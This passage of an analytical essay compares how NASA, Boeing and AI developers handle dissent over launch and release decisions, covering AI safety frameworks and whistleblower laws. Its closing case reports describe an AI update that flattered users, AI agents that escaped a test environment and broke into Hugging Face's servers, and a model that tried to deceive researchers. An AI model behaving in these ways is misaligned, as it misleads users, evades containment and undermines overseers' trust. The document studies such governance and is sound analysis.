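The seminar also warns against "churn", which covers both unresolved disputes where nobody files a dissent and threats to file one that delay decisions. Telling people to file or move on can end a pointless argument, but it could also discourage an engineer who needs another week to find out whether a worry is justified.

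### Two no-go votes in 2006

NASA's leaders openly overrode two of their most senior reviewers before the launch of STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. On the first flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the external tank but missed the shuttle. Engineers then removed the section of foam that had failed, but Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, still worried about smaller pieces of foam that covered brackets on the tank. Both voted no-go at the review in June 2006.

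Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch anyway. He argued that the foam mainly endangered the vehicle, and that a long delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttles retired in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if an inspection in orbit found serious damage. The shuttle Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely 13 days later.

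Unlike with Challenger, the person who made the decision knew who objected and why. The disagreement also became more precise. O'Connor and Scolese thought that NASA might lose the shuttle, but they did not think it was likely to lose the crew. The launch therefore became conditional on the inspection and the shelter, both of which the crew and mission managers could check. Everyone knew that Griffin would be responsible if the foam destroyed another shuttle.

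Their votes do not seem to have hurt either man's career. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the next year, and O'Connor kept his job until 2011. But they were among the most senior people at the agency, and a junior engineer who objected could not count on the same treatment.

Overruling an objection openly does not make the foam any safer, and the safe landing is very weak evidence of who was right. Suppose someone had thought before the launch that the chance of losing the shuttle was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. After the safe landing, that person should raise the probability of the 1 in 100 figure only from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

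Overrides can also become a habit. An executive who has recorded ten objections and launched ten times without an accident may start to treat recording them as a formality. Reviewers may not resist this if the record clears them of blame. Requiring the executive to name a condition that makes the risk acceptable, such as the shelter available to the STS-121 crew, would make it harder to write a careless override.

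### Starliner before the launch

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. After a summer of arguments, NASA brought it back without a crew in September. The astronauts had planned to stay about a week but returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

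NASA released an independent investigation in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigators' findings about the organisation drew on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers. The investigators traced the trouble to well before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than their certified limit. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, and the investigators concluded that this had effectively mischaracterised the problem's severity.

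NASA and Boeing had strong reasons to launch. Jared Isaacman, the current NASA Administrator, said witnesses commonly believed that managers in the agency's Commercial Crew Program could succeed only if Starliner flew. SpaceX was already carrying astronauts, and NASA wanted a second company that could do so. The investigators named this wish as one of three root causes, along with NASA's hands-off oversight and Boeing's poor systems engineering. In the five years before the crewed flight, the launch date kept moving, and staff spent 41 months, about two thirds of that time, preparing for a launch planned less than six months away.

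### The argument over the crew's return

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators as writing that, while the capsule was docked, program and Boeing leaders kept signaling that they were ready to undock, which many staff thought premature. The technical authorities, the space station program and the flight operations staff felt that leaders undervalued or ignored their input. One interviewee compared opposing the leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". Another recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

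Others told the investigators about yelling in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, staff suspected that people were filtering the data, and some questions were called "too detailed" or "out of scope".

Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. But the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had observed the meetings, praised NASA in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) for having "presumed risk, demanding proof that the mission was safe" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review).

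Both accounts could be true of different people. The panel's praise fits NASA's final decision not to put the crew in a capsule whose thrusters it did not understand. The interviewees may have been describing the program's meetings in the weeks before. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes panel member Charlie Precourt as saying that the program and Boeing had signaled that they expected to bring the crew home in Starliner, while other parts of NASA were "not in concurrence". An engineer could have faced the wrong burden of proof for most of the summer even if the Administrator applied the right one at the end.

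Neither Roberto nor The Space Review mentions a formal dissent, so the episode is weak evidence about how well formal dissent works once someone uses it. The separate chains of authority did have some effect. The investigators wrote that "governance intervention" was needed to get more data analysed before the final decision. After that analysis, NASA kept the crew off the capsule.

On the way down, a different thruster failed, leaving the capsule with only one to control that movement. If that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died. The capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. That does not make the decision wrong, because a safe landing does not show that the risk was acceptable. The same applies to Griffin's decision to launch Discovery.

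### Why a procedure on paper was not enough

NASA had technical authorities, a formal dissent procedure and a ban on retribution throughout that summer. One reason they didn't produce an open debate may be that a formal dissent challenges a decision already made, and for weeks nobody had decided how to bring the crew home. The mission management team published no agenda, and staff felt they had to attend every meeting in case the decision was made there. Before a decision was made, engineers could object only in meetings, where people were yelling.

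The procedure also takes time and data, and the engineers were short of both. They told the investigators they did not have enough time to evaluate the data and work out what had gone wrong. A ban on retribution also cannot do much for people who ask "Why bother?" because they expect to be ignored.

It was also unclear who was in charge. NASA classifies an unexpected loss of controlled flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and declaring one would have established who decided what. Precourt said that an early declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about decision-making authority. NASA declared the mishap only when the report came out in February 2026, 20 months after the thrusters failed. Google's reviews start automatically when a service loses data, but somebody at NASA had to decide to call the flight a mishap, which would have embarrassed a program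 that depended on Starliner's success.

The investigators recommended the mishap classification, so that NASA's databases would record the flight. Compliance Podcast Network lists several of their other recommendations:

- Leaders should speak openly with staff about their own accountability.
- They should hold a stand-down day to discuss what happened and begin to rebuild trust.
- The program should check regularly how staff are coping.
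- It should rotate the most stressful jobs and protect time for analysis.

The investigators also drafted a sample plan for restoring trust. Most of the plan depends on how willingly managers carry it out. Protected time for analysis is easier to check and would help with a problem the engineers reported.

It would also help if mission managers announced at the start of such a dispute that the capsule will return without a crew unless the technical authorities agree otherwise by a set date. With that default, engineers would not have to win an argument to keep the crew off the capsule, and everyone would know which meeting would decide the matter.

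Isaacman has since said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the faults, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not board it before 2028. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) also describes his promise of "leadership accountability". Budget cuts may also make independent review harder. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that they will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and a technical authority without the staff to run its own analysis has to rely on the program's.

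### Boeing employees who check Boeing's aircraft

Some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft for the FAA and can approve a design or an aircraft on the regulator's behalf. This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, new software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*, some engineers in this role alleged that managers had interfered to limit safety testing during the MAX's development. Boeing had surveyed the employees who did this work in 2016, and a US House committee published the results in 2020. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

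These numbers are high for people whose job is to say no when necessary, but they don't show that pressure caused the crashes. An international group of regulators found in 2019 that different people had received only fragments of the information about the software, which made its dangers hard to recognise. Protecting reviewers who object doesn't help when they don't know about the danger.

In December 2020 Congress prohibited supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with work that employees do on the FAA's behalf. The ban covers harassment, threats, and assigning these employees duties that conflict with their checks. The same law made new appointments to this role subject to FAA approval and required the FAA to set up an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

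The panel reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's written safety procedures followed international and FAA standards, but were so complex and changed so often that they confused employees. Koenig (2024), in *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*, adds that employees who check the company's planes questioned whether they could raise issues without retaliation. Boeing had by then reorganised these employees' management to make them more independent. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* notes that managers could still retaliate through salary and ranking, which is much easier to disguise than dismissing someone.

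In spring 2024 the engineers' union, SPEEA, claimed that Boeing had retaliated against two delegated engineers. It said they had insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo some analysis to meet new FAA guidance, and had received poor appraisals after winning the argument. Boeing said that its investigators had found no evidence of retaliation. In a memo, SPEEA (2024) wrote that Boeing had last assured it in the summer of 2022 that retaliation was under control. The union has its own interests, and the same memo treats the movement of work away from its members as a safety problem. An outsider would find it hard to settle a dispute over two appraisals.

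Congress's ban on interfering with reviewers has not ended the pressure on them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a long list of violations. One allegation was that an employee had pressed a delegated reviewer to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the reviewer had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The alleged incident took place well after the ban. The FAA did learn of it, however, and proposed to fine the company rather than the reviewer.

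Boeing also promised to improve its internal reporting system after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. Employees had complained that their reports got no reply. A supervisor's answer could go automatically to both the employee and the senior managers who received the original report, so that those managers would notice a missing or poor reply. Boeing later said that employees were filing many more reports. As with pilots' reports to NASA, the increase alone does not show that trust has grown.

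### Objections that no inquiry examines

Accident investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they mostly find objections that managers should have listened to. They have no reason to interview an engineer who predicted a disaster that didn't happen, or one whose objection led to a repair and a safe launch. The discussion the night before the Challenger launch had the same weakness, because it concentrated on flights with damaged seals and gave less attention to flights without damage.

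Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 launches and 10 end in accidents. Investigators find that managers had overridden an objection before 8 of the 10. This sounds damning, but its meaning depends on the 990 launches that nobody investigated:

| Launches that went ahead despite an objection | Accident rate after an override | Accident rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 1% |
| 80 | 10% | 0.2% |

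The accident reports would be identical in both cases. In the first, reviewers objected to most launches, and their objections did not predict accidents. In the second, a launch that went ahead over an objection was about 46 times as likely to end in an accident as one that drew no objection.

Hindsight can make the objections look even better. After an accident, people search their emails for early warnings and may remember a passing doubt as a firm prediction, but nobody does this after a safe landing. The Challenger and Columbia inquiries are therefore good evidence of how an objection can fail to reach the people who decide, but not of how often overriding an objection is a mistake.

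NASA may already have the records needed to study how often formal dissents were justified. Its rules require programs to keep management's decision on every formal dissent, including dissents about missions that later succeeded. Hyde and colleagues taught their seminar with cases that no accident board would have had reason to examine, involving an X-ray telescope and a laser instrument. Researchers could collect such cases and ask independent engineers to judge each objection on the evidence available at the time, without telling them how the mission ended.

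## Company rules and laws: who may stop an AI release and who is protected

NASA's programs must keep a record of management's decision on every formal dissent, but the release rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't require this. The companies' rules set out in some detail who decides whether to release a model, and both companies promise not to punish employees who report certain problems. The rules offer much less to evaluators (employees who test models) whose only objection is that the evidence of safety is too weak.

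### OpenAI: a group that advises and an executive who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, gives the most detailed public account of how the company decides on releases that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to satisfy regulators, still refers readers to it. The rules may soon change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. The 2025 process runs as follows:

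1. Staff report on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

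The advisory group can therefore advise against a launch but can't block it. The framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster", because executives may decide without it. Executives also appoint its members and chair. Members serve one year, and executives choose whether to reappoint them. Rotation brings in fresh views, the company's stated reason for it, but a member who often advises against launches could lose the seat within months without anyone dismissing them.

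The chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI promises to document that decision and the reasons for it, and employees can ask for a summary. It does not promise to record members' disagreements with the chair, so the directors could learn that the group recommended a release without learning that some members opposed it.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, quotes the chair of the board's committee as testifying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

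OpenAI added further checks in November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review before staff use is especially important because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. AI companies have also published least about this kind of internal decision.

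OpenAI says it will halt training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short of the standard. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, which the Challenger and Columbia engineers would have welcomed. The company wants the evidence presented as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. By November, safety cases were part of the company's process, though they may not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

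If the Monday meeting used a safety case, the product team would have to argue that the AI agent is safe enough, and the reviewer would only have to point out how weak the second test was. The outcome would still depend on who judged the argument. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, which is weaker than requiring it to.

The group also depends on the staff who assess the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

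Two smaller OpenAI rules could help a reviewer. For models covered by the new laws, OpenAI promises to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. This gives a later critic something specific to check. The case for the 2006 shuttle launch similarly depended on a condition, that the crew could shelter at the space station. OpenAI can also cut off the output of a model in research within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would amount to stop-work authority if any worried researcher could give the order, but it would be much weaker if only a few managers can.

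### Anthropic: two people who must approve

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment.

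The officer has to approve relevant releases, so the officer's refusal is closer to withholding a required approval than to giving advice. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, which is when the officer's authority would matter most.

After approving a report, the two send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Written criticism should therefore reach the directors even if the chief executive rejected it. Of the published rules at these companies, this comes closest to showing dissent to the board. But the directors normally receive the criticism after the decision, and nobody has to answer the critic. Risk reports also appear every three to six months, not with each new model, so an evaluator who objects to a launch may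 have no report to comment on.

The board and the trust have to approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Executives under competitive pressure would be tempted to use that argument, so it makes sense for others to make the decision.

Outside reviewers sometimes examine the reports too. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The policy requires an outside review only when a model can largely automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. A review requested by the trust may be private. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the company doesn't have to wait for their comments before it acts.

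Anthropic issued five versions of this policy between February and July 2026. The February version dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. But the change makes an evaluator's job harder, because an evaluator who could once object that a model did not meet a fixed commitment may now also have to argue about how dangerous other companies' models are.

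### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta publish less about how they decide. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, requires a safety case once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 has research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

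| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal experts | Staff who prepare the safety case | Research and product teams |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues who comment on the report | Not specified | Reviewers from several fields |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body | Leadership team |
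| Role of the board | Can reverse the decision | Receives the report; must approve in some cases | Not specified | Not specified |
| Rule on dissent | Records the group's reasons | Sends internal feedback to the board | None | None |

None of the four frameworks gives an individual objector what the US nuclear regulator gives its staff, a written reply with reasons.

### From exit agreements to published policies

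In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Some were also not allowed to mention that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal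 activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since met some of these demands. OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy for its employees in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a policy for people who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and last announced an update to it in March 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
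|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | AI safety, the law and company policies | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, by a 24-hour line | Yes |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Who handles a report | Compliance, legal, employee relations or security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Route to the board | Some issues may go to the audit committee | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of proven breaches that pose a material safety risk |
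| Limits on confidentiality | Employees may make legally protected disclosures but may not reveal trade secrets | No agreement may stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, or from disclosing a non-disparagement clause |

OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of concern than Anthropic's, which matters to an evaluator whose company has followed its own rules but may still be making a mistake. Anthropic's policy provides a surer route to the board, since at least one director must receive any report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

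The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that Anthropic's policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other misconduct is covered by policies that Anthropic had not published. The policy seems open to some outsiders, such as organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. For concerns that don't involve a breach, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a general forum where employees can suggest safety improvements, and an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services.

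Google's and Meta's company-wide codes of conduct forbid retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, but they don't establish a specific right to object to a model's release.

Anonymous reporting also does little to protect someone whose job is to sign off on a release, because everyone in the Monday meeting would know who had refused. It is more useful to an engineer elsewhere in the company who hears that the second test was weak.

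The demand to protect people who go public with concerns is still largely unmet. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence people, but that promise doesn't allow them to publish confidential test results. OpenAI, partly on national security grounds, still forbids the disclosure of trade secrets, which a detailed warning about a model might well contain.

### How the frameworks scored

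*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave Amazon a low mark on challenging management, also compares twelve companies' safety policies more broadly. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, published it in December 2025. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion as a percentage and supported each score with quotations and an explanation. They then combined the scores, weighted by criterion.

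Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20 percent versus 75 percent. So a company that wants better governance rules can often adopt ones another AI company has already written.

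Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. Scores for speak-up culture varied widely, which again suggests that the weaker companies could copy the stronger ones. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, but Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

These scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document. A company may protect its reviewers well without mentioning it there, or may not do what it promises. Boeing's safety procedures, for example, seemed sound in writing but confused its employees. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgment. Several of the documents have changed since they were scored.

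The assessment found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. OpenAI's statement that "certain issues may" go to its audit committee is similarly vague, so an employee can't tell in advance whether the directors will hear about a report, or prove afterward that anyone broke a promise.

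### What state laws add

Unlike most company policies, laws can give employees access to a court or agency that can order the company to put things right.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework. It also contains the most specific protection for AI safety staff. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most evaluators. A developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Telling a manager can be enough to qualify, without contacting the government.

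A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of event, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. So for concerns that SB 53 covers, the law requires a route to the board, which OpenAI's own policy describes only as a possibility.

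An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an order to stop it, and recover legal fees if they win. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act leaves employee protection to the state's general labor law, which covers employees, former employees and some contractors who disclose, object to or refuse to take part in a practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This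 protection is broader than SB 53's because workers don't have to show that 50 people could die. Courts can order reinstatement and back pay.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a required review even if no employee reported it. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report illegality or a substantial and specific danger to health or safety. It protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity only if they believe in good faith that the activity would break the law. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and damages.

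### Europe's code and the proposed federal law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta declined. The code's safety chapter lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving risk assessors suitable incentives and enough independence, and anonymously surveying staff on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns.

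The code's part about incentives and independence comes closer to addressing a reviewer's everyday problem than any of the American laws do, because it covers the conditions under which people judge risk. The EU's AI Office supervises the companies, but the code gives reviewers no personal claim, so an evaluator who loses a promotion cannot use it to get the promotion back.

The EU's whistleblower directive does give people a legal claim, through the national laws that put it into effect. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former workers, provided they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law. Forbidden reprisals include negative appraisals and withheld promotions. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for its action.

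In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create national protections for employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, certain security weaknesses, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, with remedies that include reinstatement and double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. As of December 2026, it has not become law. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

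### An evaluator who refuses to sign

Suppose the evaluator who tested the AI agent refuses to sign on Monday and writes that 3 cases followed by 1 prove very little. The vice-president signs instead. Neither the refusal nor the release breaks any law or company policy. Nine months later, the evaluator is eligible for promotion, but the company promotes a colleague. A manager says privately that the evaluator is "not a team player".

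A second version is the same except that the tests suggest the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows whether each rule would protect the evaluator if it applied where they worked.

| Rule | Password misuse | Possible help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Probably, since it covers safety concerns | Probably |
| Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches | No | Only if the evaluator reported a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
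| SB 53 | No | Yes, if the evaluator disclosed the danger with reasonable cause |
| New York's labor law | Doubtful | Probably, even for the refusal itself |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Doubtful | Probably for reporting the danger, but not for refusing |
| EU code of practice | No personal claim | No personal claim |
| EU whistleblower directive | No | Only for reporting a breach of EU law |
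| Proposed federal act | Doubtful | Probably, if Congress passes it |

In the password case, only OpenAI's policy clearly has a good chance of applying, and OpenAI's own staff would investigate the complaint. Yet this is the more ordinary kind of dispute, in which an agent does real harm, such as deleting 1,200 invoices, but causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

The laws also mostly protect people who disclose information, while a reviewer's main act is to withhold approval. Writing down the reasons helps, because a memo to a manager can count as a disclosure under SB 53. But because the law protects only people who report danger, a reviewer who puts the chance of serious harm at 5 percent and considers the evidence weak has a reason to claim a "specific and substantial danger" instead. A court might later decide that the reviewer had no reasonable cause for the stronger claim.

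The evaluator would have a better case if the launch had broken a published procedure. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework required an evaluator's signature and the vice-president launched without it, reporting that could be protected even if the danger was modest. Clear procedural rules can therefore protect reviewers better than vague promises about acceptable risk.

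The main companies have limited this effect, perhaps unintentionally. OpenAI treats the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, but that document only points to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate documents. It is therefore unclear whether skipping a step in either company's more detailed policy would break the law. SaferAI's researchers add that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

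Even an evaluator with a valid claim would have trouble proving it. If 10 evaluators are eligible and the company promotes 4, each has on average a 60 percent chance of not being promoted for ordinary reasons. California's rule on the burden of proof helps, but the evaluator must first show that the objection contributed to the decision. The manager's remark might be enough. Without it, the company could point to five others who had never objected and weren't promoted either.

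It would be risky to guarantee that no evaluator is denied promotion after refusing to sign off. A poor evaluator could refuse to sign something shortly before each promotion round, and reviewers who lose nothing by blocking releases may block too many. A company could instead promise that no single refusal with written reasons will count against anyone, and judge evaluators on the quality of their reasons over many reviews. Someone outside the product division could check promotion decisions about recent objectors before they become final, much as the nuclear regulator's reprisal study proposed. If the company put the promise in its SB 53 framework, the state would also have grounds to fine it for breaking that promise.

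## Case reports: contested release decisions at AI developers

Outsiders seldom hear about refusals to sign like this evaluator's. OpenAI has published an account of a similar case, in which it launched an update despite some testers' doubts and withdrew it a few days later.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

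OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch:

| Check | What it involved | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not cover |
| Expert testers | Staff who spent time talking to the model | Some felt that its behavior was "slightly off" |
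| User trial | A small number of ChatGPT users | Users seemed to like it |

The testers' objection was vague. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these impressions, and it launched because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI now describes the launch as "the wrong call".

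The user trial was a poor test of whether the update was too sycophantic, because users may enjoy flattery. Suppose one update in five is too sycophantic, and that users like 90 percent of those updates but only 60 percent of the others. A good trial result then raises the chance that an update is too sycophantic from 20 to 27 percent. On these invented numbers, the result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried, but the company treated it as a reason to discount the testers' doubts.

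The account is fairly good evidence of what happened, since a company has little reason to invent a mistake like this. But it leaves out who made the decision, whether any tester asked for a delay or only mentioned a doubt, and how testers had felt about earlier updates. If they had found something slightly off in every earlier update, their doubts about this one would have been a weak reason to stop it.

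### Which concerns can block a launch

Before the update, OpenAI's tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. It tested whether models made things up or deceived people, but used those results more to track overall progress than to decide on launches. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches because of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier.

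In the threshold model, this raises q, the chance that an objection stops a release. A tester no longer needs a failed test to be taken seriously. However, the company did not say how strong an impression has to be or who decides.

Blocking every update that made a tester uneasy would stop too many good ones. Suppose again that one update in five is bad, and that testers sense a problem in 80 percent of the bad ones and 30 percent of the good ones. They would raise doubts about 40 percent of all updates, and most of those updates would be good. A tester's unease is therefore a better reason to test for another week than to cancel a launch.

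OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with the new rule, since the model had tried to deceive researchers, but it doesn't show that the rule caused the cancellation. The company had also had serious incidents that summer, which would have made any executive more cautious.

### The August delay

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests had missed while staff were trying it out. OpenAI paused staff access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

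On August 18, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company's two main reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* adds that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

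So an incident and a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance both contributed. The "cannot rule out" standard matters as much as the threshold itself, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. Suppose the company in the Monday meeting had to rule out that the AI agent misuses passwords in more than 1 percent of tasks. To do so with 95 percent confidence, the product team would need about 300 consecutive tasks without a case, and one case in 200 tasks would fall well short.

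Someone still has to judge whether the evidence meets a threshold. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical abilities, but did not say in its announcement who reached that judgment or whether anyone disagreed.

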